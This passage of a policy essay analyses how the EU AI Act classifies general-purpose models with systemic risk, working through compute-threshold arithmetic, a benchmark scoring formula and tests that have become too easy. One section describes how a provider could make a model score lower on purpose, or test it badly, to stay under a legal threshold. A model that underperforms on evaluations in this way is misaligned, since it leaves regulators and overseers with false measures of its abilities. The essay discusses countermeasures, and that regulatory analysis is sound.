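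The evidence of danger is also thin. The paper acknowledges that its ratings are subjective, that it includes no experiments, and that it treats the difficulty of getting materials and a laboratory as only one of its seven steps. It makes a reasonable case for changing the law so that someone has to assess models like ESM3, but it is much less convincing as a reading of current law.

### Who bears the uncertainty

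For a model above the compute threshold, the provider bears nearly all of the burden. In one hypothetical case, a company decides in January to plan a training run of 2.3 × 10^25 operations. It notifies the Commission within two weeks and submits forecasts that the model will lag well behind the leading models. The run passes 10^25 operations in April, but the Commission doesn't decide until September, because Article 52 sets no deadline.

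The company has to comply with the extra duties from April to September, whether or not the Commission accepts its arguments. If the Commission accepts them, the duties end in September, when the company receives the decision. If it rejects them, the duties continue, and a company that did nothing in the meantime has been in breach for five months.

Since August 2026, a breach can lead to more than a fine. Asked on 11 September about the incidents involving OpenAI's agents, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said that in extreme cases the Commission can "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" (KIberblick, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, 2026). A cautious provider near the threshold will probably accept the classification rather than contest it.

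No designation, contested notification or court case about the systemic-risk tier was publicly known by early December 2026. There may have been some, because Article 52 doesn't require the Commission to publish its exchanges with providers. The article does require a public, up-to-date list of the models in the tier, with protection for trade secrets, but no such list seems to have appeared.

The AI Office evidently has a working view of which providers have models with systemic risk. When it sent its first information requests in August, it asked those providers additional questions about Article 55, according to Mätzler. Boursorama's *IA : après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations* (2026) reported that the requests went to dozens of companies. The chairs of the Code's safety chapter expected only 5 to 15 providers in the upper tier, so most recipients were probably outside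 it. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, didn't name the companies when she confirmed the requests to Euractiv (*L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*), so outsiders can't tell where the Office has drawn the line.

The Office depends heavily on information from providers, who estimate their own compute, forecast their own test scores and decide whether they have anything to notify. Three civil-society groups, The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain, objected to this dependence in an open letter to EU leaders that Uuk summarised in November. They want the EU to be able to check providers' claims about compute and evaluation results itself. The Office's AI safety unit has only about 40 people, according to New York Times reporting cited by Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*.

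It is also unclear how far the procedure applies to models that a company has not released. The same reporting described enforcement over the July break-in at Hugging Face as uncertain, because the Act generally exempts testing before release. Andrš (2026), in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, warns companies against relying on this exemption, since the Act may cover models that they never release publicly. Under the guidelines, a provider may also have to give notice of a model before deciding whether to release it.

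The public bears more of the risk from models below the compute threshold. If the Commission designates one of these models as equivalent to those already classified as having systemic risk, the extra duties begin only when the provider is told of the decision. Until then, nobody has to assess the model for systemic risks under Article 55, even if it is just as capable.

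## A fixed compute threshold as a remedy

The Act itself works around the missing starting point in Article 3(64) by setting a training compute threshold of 10^25 operations in Article 51(2). A provider can check its compute against this threshold without comparing its model with rivals or knowing what harm the model could do.

*Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele et al., 2025), a study for the Joint Research Centre, suggests that the legislature probably chose 10^25 to capture models as advanced as the best ones at the time of drafting. If so, the threshold still depends on a 2023 judgement about which models were most advanced, but providers can apply it without repeating that judgement.

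*AI Agents Should be Regulated* (2025) contains the objection that figures such as 10^25 "are arbitrary and lack scientific grounding". That is fair, but a speed limit of 50 km/h is also arbitrary, and drivers can still tell whether they are breaking it. Almost any fixed number would remove the self-reference from the definitions. The choice still matters because it determines whether the models above the threshold are the ones the legislature wanted to cover.

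### Counting the operations

For a language model, developers usually estimate training compute (C) from the number of parameters (N) and the number of tokens in the training data (D):

C ≈ 6 × N × D

For each token, the model multiplies an input by each parameter and adds the result to a running sum, which takes two operations per parameter. Calculating how to adjust the parameters then takes about four more, for a total of about six.

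Meta's Llama 3.1 405B has 405 billion parameters, and Meta trained it on 15.6 trillion tokens:

6 × (405 × 10^9) × (15.6 × 10^12) ≈ 3.8 × 10^25

This is nearly four times the threshold. Erben and colleagues also did a more detailed calculation that accounts for the very long texts used in part of the training. It gives 4.06 × 10^25, so the simple formula's result is only about 6% too low.

DeepSeek-V3, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, needs more care because it is a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its parameters for any one token. It has 671 billion parameters, of which 37 billion are active at a time, and DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens:

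6 × (37 × 10^9) × (14.8 × 10^12) ≈ 3.3 × 10^24

That is a third of the threshold. Using all 671 billion parameters in the formula would give 6.0 × 10^25, well above it. Erben and colleagues say that only active parameters count. The European Commission's guidelines give the formula with the *total* number of parameters, but only for dense models, which use every parameter for every token. A provider that overlooked this condition would put DeepSeek-V3 in the wrong tier.

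A regulator can check such figures against the hardware. The total should be the number of chips, times their peak speed, times the share of that speed they reach in practice, times the running time. Meta used 16,384 chips with a peak of about 10^15 operations a second. If they ran at 40% of that, 3.8 × 10^25 operations would take about 67 days, which fits the two to four months that Erben and colleagues say is usual for the largest runs. DeepSeek had 2,048 chips of similar speed. At 40% of peak speed, they would need 47 days to reach the lower figure and more than two years to reach the higher one.

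Deciding which computation to count is harder. Recital 111 includes all computation intended to enhance a model's capabilities before deployment, and the Commission's guidelines list examples.

| Computation spent on | Does it count? |
| --- | --- |
| Pre-training, fine-tuning and anything else that directly updates the model's parameters | Yes |
| Generating private synthetic data (training data written by a model), including samples the provider throws away | Yes |
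| Training other models whose weights the provider merges into this one | Yes |
| Generating synthetic data that is publicly accessible | No |
| Evaluations and red-teaming | No |
| Experiments that only taught the engineers something | No |
| Training the larger model from which a provider distils a smaller one | No |
| Training reward models and other helper models | No |

Experts could reasonably have drawn this list differently. If a company builds a mixture-of-experts model out of ten existing models that took 2 × 10^24 operations each to train, the guidelines seem to require it to add up the ten figures, which gives 2 × 10^25 and puts the new model above the threshold. Erben and colleagues would by default count only the largest of the ten, which puts it far below the threshold, because combining models mostly reuses abilities the models already have.

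Providers also need only estimate compute to within 30%, in their best judgement, so a reported 8 × 10^24 is acceptable even if the true total is 1.04 × 10^25. If the estimate is between about 7.7 × 10^24 and 1.4 × 10^25, the model could be above or below the 10^25 threshold. That still leaves much less room for disagreement than the question of which models are the most advanced.

### The case for compute

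Erben and colleagues consider compute the best available indicator of capability before deployment, partly because providers know it early. They add that compute correlates with cost, so a threshold mostly affects companies that can afford to comply.

Compute also predicts capability fairly well overall. Erben and colleagues cite a comparison of 231 language models in which larger training runs led to better next-token prediction, the skill that pre-training directly improves. The link to test scores is weaker. Compute helps predict average performance across many tasks but is unreliable for any single task, which is a problem if the concern is a specific task such as finding security flaws.

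Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, tested how well benchmark scores predict training compute. It hid the training compute of several models, estimated it from their scores, and compared the estimates with the true figures. On average the estimates were wrong by a factor of 2.2, with a 90% range of 1.1 to 5.0. So compute and scores are clearly related, but a model trained with just under 10^25 floating-point operations can easily perform like one trained with well over that number.

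It is much less clear whether compute predicts *risk*. Heim and Koessler's *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024), an earlier paper with the same main title, gave "risk-tracking" as a reason to regulate by compute. The 2025 study, which Lennart Heim also co-wrote, instead lists "capability-tracking" and calls the relationship between capabilities and systemic risk "poorly understood". The more modest wording suits Article 51(2), which presumes only high-impact capabilities.

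Verifying a model's compute takes fewer resources than a full evaluation. However, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) points out that regulators rely on figures that companies report about themselves. Erben and colleagues recommend requiring both the formula and the hardware calculation, protecting whistleblowers, and investigating any model that performs unusually well for its declared compute. Cloud companies could confirm how much computing a customer used, but it is unclear whether the Act gives the Commission the power to demand their data.

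### Capability that the total misses

Developers keep finding ways to get the same performance from less training compute. In Epoch AI's test, DeepSeek-V2's scores implied 4.6 × 10^24 training operations, but it used only 1.0 × 10^24. The scores of Alibaba's Qwen-2.5 72B implied 1.5 × 10^25, but it used 7.9 × 10^24. The Qwen gap is within the method's normal error, so it proves little by itself, but the DeepSeek-V2 gap is near the edge of that range and is harder to dismiss.

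These gains affect followers more than leaders. According to Erben and colleagues, the leading companies have so far put their efficiency gains into larger models rather than cutting their spending. As long as they do this, a fixed threshold will still cover them. It will miss a company that reaches the same capabilities a year later with less compute.

Distillation, in which a small model learns from the outputs of a large one, makes such copies easier. Suppose a company spends 5 × 10^25 operations training a large model with 400 billion active parameters, then has it write a trillion tokens of private training data. Writing takes two operations per parameter per token, so this adds 8 × 10^23. The company then trains a model with 20 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens, including the new data, for 1.2 × 10^24. Under the guidelines, the small model's total is 2.0 × 10^24, a fifth of the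 threshold, because the large model's training doesn't count. This rule has a sensible purpose, since counting that training would put every small model with a large teacher in the upper tier, however weak it was. But it also means that the total doesn't measure how much the small model learned.

Models can also improve their answers by computing more when someone uses them. DeepSeek-V3 needs about 7.4 × 10^10 operations per token, so a 500-token answer takes 3.7 × 10^13. If a user has it make a hundred attempts of 10,000 tokens each and keep the best, the answer takes 2,000 times as much computing, while the training total stays the same. *Beyond Training* (2026) gives a hypothetical example of a capability that takes 10^26 training operations in a model that answers in one pass, but perhaps only 10^24 in a model that reasons at length or samples repeatedly. There is already a trend towards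 heavier use. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported in November 2026 that the world's capacity to run AI agents had grown 4.6-fold in a year, against 2.6-fold for computing capacity as a whole.

In 2025, Epoch AI judged that OpenAI's reasoning models o1-mini, o3-mini and o4-mini were probably trained with less than 10^25 FLOP, because they are small. It did not try to infer the compute of reasoning models from their benchmark scores, since the usual relationship between scores and compute may not hold for them.

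Some dangerous changes add very little to a model's total training compute. Erben and colleagues calculated the compute used in one late training stage of Tülu 405B, a model built on Llama 3.1. This stage, which trains the model to prefer the better of two answers, took about 5 × 10^20 operations, roughly a hundred-thousandth of the original training. The average score rose only from 58.2 to 61.2, but they warn that such techniques can strengthen particular abilities that matter for systemic risk. Narrow models such as ESM3 are another gap in a compute threshold.

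Capabilities also spread quickly to developers outside the leading group. Epoch AI found in October 2026 that the best model with downloadable weights, Z.ai's GLM-5.3, had the cyber capabilities that the best closed models had six to seven months earlier. This lag suggests roughly how long a threshold that covers only the leaders' models would keep a given danger under supervision. Epoch AI compared capabilities rather than training compute, however, so the finding doesn't establish that such models fall below 10^25 FLOP.

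A compute threshold may also influence what companies build. Meyers, Schnurr and Larouche (2025) address this problem in a paper for the think tank CERRE. According to the summary in CERRE's *Technological neutrality at the heart of effective AI regulation*, regulating by compute could lock in particular technologies and business models and may not reliably capture the level of risk. Amazon and Microsoft, which both have an interest in whether AI is regulated by compute, were among the members that supported or contributed to the project, though CERRE attributes the views to the authors alone.

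Erben and colleagues similarly worry about definitions that reward designs with a low official count. They think networks that replace most multiplications with simpler operations could reduce the six in the formula to 0.16, which would put Llama 3.1 405B at about 10^24 operations. But they derive 0.16 from energy savings rather than a count of operations, and the Commission wants every operation counted equally whatever its numerical precision, so a provider would be unwise to rely on that figure.

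### How many models are above the line

By mid-2025, Epoch AI had identified 33 publicly disclosed models trained with at least 10^25 operations, not counting later versions built on the same training run. It thought another 22 were probably below that threshold but couldn't rule them out. It rated only nine of the 33 estimates as high-precision and ten as speculative. Where developers had published too little, it often estimated compute from test scores, so for outsiders the compute figure can depend on the very capability it is supposed to predict. Providers don't have this problem, because they know how much compute they used.

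Epoch AI's list runs from Inflection-2, at 1.0 × 10^25 FLOP, to xAI's Grok-3, at 4.6 × 10^26. It includes the original GPT-4 of March 2023, at an estimated 2.1 × 10^25. GPT-4 still passes the threshold, though it is no longer among the most advanced models. The threshold now selects models trained with at least as much compute as the leading models of 2023, which is a clear category but no longer matches the reference to the "most advanced" models in Article 3(64).

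Newer totals are mostly forecasts, such as Kumar and Manning's median of 45 models by the end of 2025. Erben and colleagues' projections for dates up to August 2026 range from 25 to 2,007 models, which is too wide a range for planning an office's staff. The 33 models on Epoch AI's list come from 12 developers, which is within the range that the chairs of the Code's safety chapter expected.

### The Commission's power to change the figure

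Article 51(3) requires the Commission to keep the thresholds up to date, but only "when necessary", so the Commission decides when the duty arises. The paragraph sets no timetable or formula. It mentions two reasons for a change, algorithmic improvements and more efficient hardware, which would move the threshold in opposite directions. Better algorithms let a model reach a given ability with fewer operations, which is a reason to lower the threshold. Better hardware makes operations cheaper, so the leading developers use more of them, and a threshold meant for those developers has to rise.

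The Commission faced this conflict in 2025. DeepSeek had just become famous for matching leading models at a fraction of the reported cost, and Out-Law asked the Commission what this meant for the threshold (*EU AI Act rules on GPAI models under DeepSeek review*). Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier replied that large numbers of models were probably above the threshold, while DeepSeek had shown that "frontier capabilities can also be reached with less compute". He said that the threshold should change over time and that benchmarks should supplement it. Out-Law noted that raising the threshold would suit the Commission's campaign to cut red tape, whereas lowering it would take account of DeepSeek's results.

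Erben and colleagues recommend raising the threshold to 10^26, because 10^25 covers too many models, including older ones that probably pose no systemic risk. The Joint Research Centre published their study in October 2025, as one of six on general-purpose models. They also want a review twice a year, and they think compute works best for picking out the top 10 to 20 models. That figure is useful because the Act doesn't say how many models count as the most advanced. The advice is not binding, and they admit that they would probably have recommended something different a year earlier.

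As of early December 2026, the Commission appears not to have adopted a delegated act changing the figure, although LexisNexis reported that a review was among its priorities for the year. In September, *Beyond Training* still listed 10^25 as the threshold in force.

### Raising, lowering or indexing

Erben and colleagues ask the regulator what the threshold is for, and the answer largely determines whether it should rise or fall. If it is meant to help officials anticipate what is coming, it should rise with the largest models, but if it is meant to cover every model with a given level of ability, it should fall as algorithms improve. The table applies four possible thresholds to five models, using the estimates above and Epoch AI's speculative figure of 1.5 × 10^26 for Claude Opus 4.

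| Threshold | DeepSeek-V3 | GPT-4 | Llama 3.1 405B | Claude Opus 4 | Grok-3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Lowered to 3 × 10^24 | Above | Above | Above | Above | Above |
| Unchanged at 10^25 | Below | Above | Above | Above | Above |
| Indexed to a tenth of Grok-3 (4.6 × 10^25) | Below | Below | Below | Above | Above |
| Raised to 10^26 | Below | Below | Below | Above | Above |

Raising the figure to 10^26 would shorten the list at first. Of the 25 models for which Epoch AI gives a number, only Grok-3 and Claude Opus 4 would remain, though some of the eight without a number might too. But Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projects about 30 notable models above 10^26 by the start of 2027, with 10 in its conservative scenario and 80 in its aggressive one. That is roughly the number that exceeded 10^25 in mid-2025. The median projection rises to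 235 models by 2030. The same projection has the largest training run growing about 4.6-fold a year, so a tenfold increase in the threshold would offset about a year and a half of growth.

Lowering the threshold to 3 × 10^24 FLOP would bring in DeepSeek-V3, but also Qwen-2.5 72B and other mid-sized models from 2024, including many from smaller companies. The threshold would have to be lowered again whenever someone found a more efficient training method. Erben and colleagues regard lowering the threshold as a last resort, and suggest that the regulator might have to add a condition about when a model was developed, to keep old ones out.

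Indexing means tying the threshold to the leading models. Kumar and Manning describe a rule that sets it at a tenth of the compute used in the largest training run so far. Similarly, Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models* defines frontier models as those in the top ten by training compute at release. Like Kumar and Manning, Epoch AI expects such a group to stay small. In its median scenario, about 11 notable models come within a factor of ten of the largest run in 2030.

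A threshold tied to the largest training run can jump, though. Before Grok-3 came out in February 2025, the largest run with a numerical estimate on Epoch AI's list was Gemini 1.0 Ultra, at 5.0 × 10^25, which would have put the threshold at 5.0 × 10^24. Grok-3 alone would have raised it to 4.6 × 10^25. A company that began training a model of 2 × 10^25 in January would have planned for the upper tier and finished well below the new threshold. Erben and colleagues propose following the general growth trend instead of the single largest run, and publishing expected thresholds in advance to help developers plan. They warn that leading laboratories could disclose or withhold information about their training runs to influence the threshold.

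Article 51(3) lets the Commission amend thresholds, and whether a formula counts as one is arguable. The Commission could avoid this question by calculating a new number every six months and adopting it as a delegated act. But Parliament and the Council can take up to six months to object, during which training compute roughly doubles, so one update might only just take effect when the next was due.

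Of these options, an index that follows the trend fits Article 3(64) best, because it tracks the leading models without anyone having to rank their capabilities. It does not address the other half of Regnier's statement. GPT-4 used about six times as much compute as DeepSeek-V3, the newer and stronger model, so any compute threshold that excludes GPT-4 also excludes DeepSeek-V3. The Commission could designate such models individually, as Out-Law expected it to consider doing for DeepSeek, but it would then need evidence of their capabilities.

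## A benchmark score as a remedy

Benchmark results are the obvious evidence for designating a model such as DeepSeek-V3, and a cut-off score could give providers a figure to check, as the compute threshold does now. The Act allows for this by mentioning benchmarks in Article 51(1)(a). Hobbhahn and colleagues, in their study for the Joint Research Centre, describe a scoring method in enough detail that a reader can try it with a calculator. They offer it as a way to find out whether a model has high-impact capabilities, but leave open whether it is suitable for classifying models under Article 51.

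### Turning test results into one number

The regulator starts by choosing the tests, perhaps with the help of an expert group. Each test should be widely accepted and hard enough to tell the best models apart. It should also measure either general abilities or a skill that the other tests don't cover. Providers should be able to obtain each test, and Hobbhahn and colleagues suggest that running it should take at most roughly $1,000 or three days' work by one skilled person.

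They suggest six tests. MMLU-Pro has exam questions in many subjects, GPQA-diamond has graduate-level science questions, MATH-level-5 has hard mathematics problems, and HumanEval has short programming tasks. In SWE-bench Verified and MLE-bench, the model works as an agent on software and machine-learning projects. Providers would run only a subset of each of these two tests because the full versions are expensive. The study's worked example uses the first four tests and 33 models.

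Raw results from different tests are hard to combine, because five extra points mean more on a test where all models score about the same than on one where their scores vary widely. The method therefore standardises each result by subtracting the 33 models' average score on that test and dividing by the spread of their scores.

The next step is principal component analysis. With two tests, each model is a dot on a chart, with its mathematics result on one axis and its programming result on the other. If models that are good at one are usually good at the other, the dots form a long, narrow cloud. The first principal component is the line that runs along the length of this cloud, and a model's position on the line is its general score. With four tests the chart has four axes, but the calculation is the same.

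In symbols, let x be a model's result on a test, m the average result, s the spread and p the weight of that test in the first component. The score is the sum of p × (x − m) / s over all the tests. Since m, s and p stay the same until the regulator repeats the analysis, the whole calculation reduces to one line. With the values that Hobbhahn and colleagues calculated, it is:

Score = 2.60 × A + 3.27 × B + 2.30 × C + 1.98 × D − 5.25

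Here A is the model's result on MMLU-Pro, B on GPQA-diamond, C on MATH-level-5 and D on HumanEval, each written as a fraction (0.732 for 73.2%). A model with average results on all four tests scores zero, and one with perfect results scores 4.90. The tests have nearly equal weight in the component, between 23% and 26% each. GPQA-diamond has the largest multiplier because the models' results on it varied least.

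Hobbhahn and colleagues also offer a simpler version, in which the regulator puts every test on a scale from 0 to 1 and takes a weighted average, with weights from the analysis or its own judgement. They think this would lose little accuracy, and recommend it if the regulator wants a method that a large audience can follow.

### Two models change places

Meta's Llama 3.1 405B got 73.2% on MMLU-Pro, 35.9% on GPQA-diamond, 45.2% on MATH-level-5 and 82.9% on HumanEval:

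2.60 × 0.732 + 3.27 × 0.359 + 2.30 × 0.452 + 1.98 × 0.829 − 5.25 ≈ 0.51

The study's table lists 0.523 because it uses unrounded weights. GPT-4o, the reference model in the example, scores 0.993, so Llama falls short. DeepSeek-V3 scores 1.827 and passes easily.

| Model | Training compute (FLOP) | Above 10^25? | Score | At or above GPT-4o's 0.993? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 3.8 × 10^25 | Yes | 0.523 | No |
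| DeepSeek-V3 | 3.3 × 10^24 | No | 1.827 | Yes |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 7.9 × 10^24 | No | 1.108 | Yes |

The score reverses the compute threshold's result for all three models. A benchmark should do this for DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen2.5-72B, since it measures what a model can do regardless of how much compute its developer used to train it.

Llama's case is less clear. More than half of its gap to GPT-4o comes from GPQA-diamond, where it scored eight percentage points lower, a difference of about 16 of the test's 198 questions. A low score alone also wouldn't remove Llama from the upper tier, though Meta could use it to contest the presumption based on compute.

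### Testing in stages

Most models are far less capable than the leading ones, and running every test on them would waste money. Hobbhahn and colleagues therefore propose three stages, with pass marks they call illustrative. A model that scores below 65% on MMLU-Pro takes no further tests. The rest take GPQA-diamond and MATH-level-5, where they need at least 40% and 45% respectively. Only models that pass this stage take the remaining tests, including the expensive agent tests, and receive an overall score.

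In the study's own data, MMLU-Pro alone removes 19 of the 33 models. Three more fail the second stage, including Llama 3.1 405B, which passes the mathematics threshold by 0.2 points but falls four points short of the GPQA threshold. Of the 11 models left, nine score at least as high as GPT-4o. The same nine would qualify if every model took every test, so testing in stages doesn't change the result in this case.

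### How far the ranking can be trusted

The first component accounts for 69% of the variation in the models' results, the second for 18% and the third for 6%. A regulator who reduces the four results to one number therefore loses nearly a third of the variation between models. Hobbhahn and colleagues took the technique from a 2024 paper by Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, in which the first three components together accounted for 97% of the variation, compared with 93% here.

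They then tested how much the ranking changes when the data change. They measured this with Kendall's tau, which is 1 if every pair of models stays in the same order and −1 if every pair is reversed.

| Change to the data | Kendall's tau |
| --- | --- |
| Random errors, standard deviation 2.5 points | 0.97 |
| Random errors, standard deviation 5 points | 0.91 |
| One of the four tests removed | 0.91 to 0.93 |
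| Two of the four tests removed | 0.80 to 0.88 |
| 20 of the 33 models removed before the analysis | 0.98 |
| 30 of the 33 models removed before the analysis | 0.81 |

The 33 models form 528 pairs, and a tau of 0.91 means that about 23 of those pairs swap order. For errors of ten points, the study gives two figures, 0.72 and 0.82, without explaining which is right.

Hobbhahn and colleagues conclude that the method is robust enough for practical purposes, though they call the analysis preliminary. Their conclusion is fair for the ranking as a whole, but a regulator has to decide about the models next to the line, and changes in the order of those models barely affect tau. Mistral Large, in tenth place, scored 0.942, which is 0.051 below GPT-4o. Four more correct answers on GPQA-diamond would have put it above GPT-4o. Mistral's shortfall of roughly 1.6 points is smaller than the standard error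 of about 2–3% that Epoch AI reaches by repeating its own GPQA runs. A retest could therefore move a model this close to the line into or out of the tier.

Some of the data are also plainly wrong. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model that DeepSeek built on V3, came 31st of 33 with a score of −2.658. It got 7.1% on GPQA-diamond, where guessing among four answers would yield about 25%. Hobbhahn and colleagues explain that it kept running out of tokens before submitting an answer, and warn that there may be other such cases. The results for Llama 2 7B, a small model from 2023, also seem wrong. It has 73.3% on MATH-level-5, slightly more than OpenAI's o1-preview, but 8.3% on MMLU-Pro. The study estimated a few missing results, which may be the cause.

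These errors affect more than the models concerned, because the averages, spreads and weights are calculated from all 33 sets of results. The study presents its numbers as a proof of concept, and nobody should use the published formula to classify a real model. The R1 case also illustrates a practical danger. If low scores mean fewer duties, a provider whose test run fails has little reason to find out why.

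### Choosing the reference model

The method needs a reference model to set the threshold, and Hobbhahn and colleagues leave the choice of model to the regulator. In the published table, that choice almost entirely determines how many models fall in the tier.

| Reference model | Its score | Models that qualify | DeepSeek-V3 | Llama 3.1 405B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| o1-preview | 2.792 | 2 | Out | Out |
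| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 2.099 | 4 | Out | Out |
| GPT-4o | 0.993 | 9 | In | Out |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 0.523 | 13 | In | In |

All four cut-offs are compatible with Article 3(64), as any cut-off would be. Principal component analysis can rank the models, but it cannot determine where "the most advanced" begins. Even the contrast between DeepSeek-V3 and Llama depends on the reference model, since only eight of the 33 would put DeepSeek-V3 in the tier and leave Llama out.

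Naming a reference model would still improve on the present law, because a provider could run the tests, put its results into the formula and know whether its model qualifies. The arbitrary part of the decision would also be visible in one place, so companies and Parliament could argue about it.

A legal threshold would have to specify the model's dated version, the prompts and the number of attempts along with the model's name. GPT-4o is a family of versions, and the study doesn't specify which one it tested. The study recorded 43.9% for GPT-4o on GPQA-diamond. Vals AI's *GPQA Diamond*, a public leaderboard, lists 50.3% for the May 2024 version and 53.8% for the November 2024 version, using somewhat different prompts. If GPT-4o's score were 53.8% and all other results stayed the same, the line would rise from 0.99 to about 1.32 and Qwen2.5-72B would drop out of the tier.

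Reference models also become outdated quickly. Hobbhahn and colleagues chose GPT-4o for February 2025 and call the choice arbitrary. By July of that year, they thought OpenAI's o1 or Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 would be more realistic. Epoch AI combines many benchmarks on one scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index. It reports that o1 scored 142.7 at its release in December 2024 and that the best score has since risen by about 14 points a year. At that rate, the leading models would now be some 28 points ahead of o1, and a threshold set at o1's level would exclude hardly any serious competitor.

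For this reason the proposal includes a revision every six months. The regulator would drop tests that have become too easy, add new ones, reset the threshold and update the instructions for running each test. If it replaces a test, it has to run the reference model on the new one, so that model must still be available. If it adds stronger models to the data, the averages rise and every score falls, so a score such as 0.99 is meaningful only within the edition in which it was calculated.

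Even six months may be too slow. Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, has the same problem with its Intelligence Index. It upgraded three of the index's tests and removed one on 16 June (Artificial Analysis, 2026). It changed the line-up again on 4 September, and a complete new version was in use by 1 November, when Raschka added its scores to an online gallery of models. A private company can make such changes by announcing them, but the Commission would need a delegated act each time, with the delay that brings, unless the first act left the details to the AI Office.

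### Tests that have become too easy

Hobbhahn and colleagues count a test as saturated when the three best models are within one percentage point of the maximum. Two of their four tests were close to saturation when they wrote. OpenAI's o3-mini scored 97.0% on HumanEval and 95.2% on MATH-level-5. They thought it plausible that HumanEval no longer separated the leading models, and suspected the same of MMLU-Pro under elaborate test conditions. They described only GPQA-diamond as "clearly not saturated".

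By late 2026, GPQA was saturated. On Vals AI's leaderboard of 1 September, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview led with 95.5%, and the top 17 models were within about three points, or six questions, of one another. Vals AI no longer runs the test on new models. VentureBeat reported that Artificial Analysis removed it from its index on 4 September, having dropped MMLU-Pro in an earlier version. In May, Epoch AI's *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks. What's Next?* (2026) had called GPQA "clearly saturated" and said the same of many classic tests in science, mathematics and coding.

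GPQA-diamond would pass the study's own check, even though three evaluators had already dismissed the test. Third place on the leaderboard is 94.7%, more than five points below the maximum, so the one-point rule would keep it. Some questions may have wrong or missing answers, in which case 95% could be the best any model can do. The proposal lets the regulator lower the maximum to account for such flaws, but the regulator would have to lower it to about 95.7% before the rule removed the test.

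The formula leaves little room between the top models once the tests are saturated. A model with 95% on all four tests scores 4.39, and a perfect one scores 4.90. All the differences between today's best models must fall within that half point, which is about the gap between Llama 3.1 405B and GPT-4o. A ranking of the leading models on the original four tests would now mostly reflect noise.

According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), tests meant to stay hard for years are now saturated within months. Its example is Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert questions on which the best models gained 30 percentage points in a year.

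### Possible replacements

The regulator could keep the method and change the tests. The current Intelligence Index, version 5.0.1, uses nine tests, none of which is among the four in the study. Artificial Analysis gives equal weight to knowledge work, coding, science and general abilities. In AA-Briefcase, which ties for the largest weight of any test, a model works through business projects that have thousands of source files and would take people several weeks.

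These tests are harder to saturate but less suited to a legal threshold. AA-Briefcase uses models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google to grade the work. These are three of the companies most affected, and if the Commission adopted the test, their models' grades would partly determine which of their competitors fall under the same duties. Some tasks are private, which protects against cheating but prevents a provider from checking its own result. Hobbhahn and colleagues want public tests where providers assess themselves, though they would also let the regulator keep hidden questions. A small part of the index also measures how often a model makes up an answer when it doesn't know one, which is arguably about reliability more than capability.

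Epoch AI's index is closer to the study's approach. It covers 264 models and 59 benchmarks, including GPQA-diamond and MATH-level-5, and a model needs results on only four of them. Epoch AI adjusts the results for lucky guesses and known errors in the questions, and uses a model's best result on each test across different settings. Because models don't all have to take the same tests, a regulator could retire old benchmarks without starting over. But some results come from the models' developers, and models with similar scores can be impossible to tell apart. The 90% range is 140.9 to 143.7 for o1 and 142.6 to 147.3 for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, so if o1 were the threshold, it would be uncertain whether Gemini was above it.

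Epoch AI expects useful new tests to be less convenient than familiar ones in at least one way. They may involve images, take much longer, need human graders or pose problems that no expert has solved. Such tests cost more to build and run, so a regulator that adopted them would probably have to raise the study's $1,000 limit.

### Doing badly on purpose

Companies want high scores for marketing, but a provider just above a legal threshold might prefer a lower one. Hobbhahn and colleagues consider two ways to get it. The provider could train the model to do worse on some or all of the tests, or it could leave the model unchanged and test it badly, for example by giving an agent poor tools.

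Their countermeasures start with exact instructions for running the tests. A model would have to reason step by step without seeing worked examples, and on three of the four question tests the provider would average three runs. In agent tests, every model would get at least a command line, Python and a tool for editing code. Providers could not train on the test questions to raise or lower their scores, and statistical checks or whistleblowers might expose those that did. If the regulator got a much better result than the provider with the same method, the regulator's result would count.

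They also rely on reputation, since customers may take a low score to mean a weak model. This restrains a company that sells itself as a leader. It is less effective against one that could publish a high score from an elaborate set-up and send the regulator a lower but equally genuine score from the prescribed procedure.

Testing in stages makes the problem worse, because a provider then needs its model to fail only one test. Suppose DeepSeek-V3's result on MMLU-Pro fell from 76.3% to 64.9%. Its overall score would still be 1.53, well above GPT-4o's, but the model would be eliminated after the first test and nobody would calculate it. The regulator could prevent this by running the later tests itself on a few of the models that fail early, especially any that do well elsewhere.

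Scores can also be too high by accident. Questions from public tests end up in training data, and a model may then memorize the answers. Prandi, Suriani and colleagues (2025), in *Bench-2-CoP*, point out that OpenAI confirmed in its GPT-4 technical report that it had included data from the MATH benchmark in the model's training. A provider whose model scores too high for this reason could end up with duties meant for a more capable model.

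### Whether a general score predicts danger

Even if the regulator solved all these problems and could measure general capability reliably, Recital 111 would still call for a strong predictor of systemic risk, which can introduce circularity. Joaquin Vanschoren, who also worked on the scoring proposal, doubts that general tests are enough. In *The Role of AI Safety Benchmarks in Evaluating Systemic Risks* (2025), another study for the Joint Research Centre, he argues that a model can do moderately well on general tests and still be able to help with a cyberattack, and do so when asked.

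Vanschoren would add safety benchmarks, which test directly for dangerous knowledge or harmful behaviour. All models would take cheap capability tests and a brief check for manipulation and loss of control, for instance in simulated chats. Models would then take detailed tests for particular risks if they exceeded a capability threshold, showed warning signs or were meant for sensitive fields such as medical diagnosis. The study calls this a "dual-trigger" framework but doesn't make clear whether a model must meet both conditions or only one. If it must meet both, a dangerous mid-range model would be missed, the case that originally worried Vanschoren.

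The tests for the second stage are at very different levels of development. Cybersecurity has mature ones, such as Meta's CyberSecEval. Several efforts are under way for chemical and biological weapons. Tests of manipulation are at an early stage, and include OpenAI's MakeMePay, in which one AI tries to talk another into handing over money. For loss of control, Vanschoren cites the time horizon measured by the research organisation METR, which is the length of task that an agent can finish half of the time. The time horizon is itself a measure of general capability, so it can't provide an independent check on a general score.

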